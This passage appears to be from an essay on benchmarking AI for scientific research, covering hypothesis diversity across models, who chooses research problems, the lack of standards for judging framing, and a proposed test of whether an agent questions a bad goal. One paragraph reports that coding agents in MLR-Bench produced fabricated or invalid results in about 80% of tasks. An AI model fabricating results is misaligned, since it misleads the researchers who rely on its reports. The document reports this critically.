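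Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. Hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar as repeated answers from a single model. For the materials papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. A laboratory that consults several models for variety will therefore gain less than it might expect. But the experiment compared only models, so it doesn't show that scientists reading the same papers would differ more, and similar ideas can still be good.

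Bisht and colleagues conclude that current systems are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences, and that larger models and better software won't be enough. They note that even in the best-known successes, such as predicting protein structures, people chose the problem and the criterion for success. This is a strong objection to citing benchmark scores as evidence that AI can run research alone. It is weaker evidence about what models can do, because if people always choose the problem, we learn little about how well a model would have chosen.

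The opposing argument is that benchmarks should measure the component skills first. A scientist who can't tell a confounded result from a sound one will probably also choose poor questions, because good questions often start from noticing that an accepted result doesn't hold up. Narrow tests also make failures easier to understand, which is why Weston and colleagues kept to a single physical problem. Many laboratories don't want to delegate the choice of problem to AI. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people had set the direction of the GPT-5 project and are "still good at picking the scientific questions".

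The most serious difficulty is that people have no agreed standard for good framing. Before discussion, the researchers in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance, partly because they valued different things. An answer key for framing would have the same problem.

MLR-Bench, which Lee and colleagues describe, lets agents propose their own ideas, and language models then review the finished papers for qualities such as novelty and soundness. But coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks they were given, so a paper can look sound when the work behind it isn't. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which most of the apparent novelty of language models' ideas disappeared once researchers carried them out, a change that a benchmark would miss if it scored ideas before anyone carried them out.

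Waiting to see which ideas succeed would be more reliable but can take decades. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that an established theorem ruled out for ordinary crystals. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years later. A panel of crystallographers in 1982 would probably have marked down an agent that proposed to pursue the pattern. But panels also reject many anomalies that really are errors, so a benchmark can't simply reward disagreement with experts.

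Some framing mistakes are clear enough to test now. A designer could give an agent the compound study and tell it to maximise gene activity. The study's records would show that the project's purpose is to keep cells alive and that the highest activity occurs in dying cells. The agent would pass if it questioned the goal before optimising for it. The test would also need controls in which the goal is sound, as in SciResearch-Eval. It would measure only whether an agent can reject a bad question, and there would still be no answer key for coming up with a good one.
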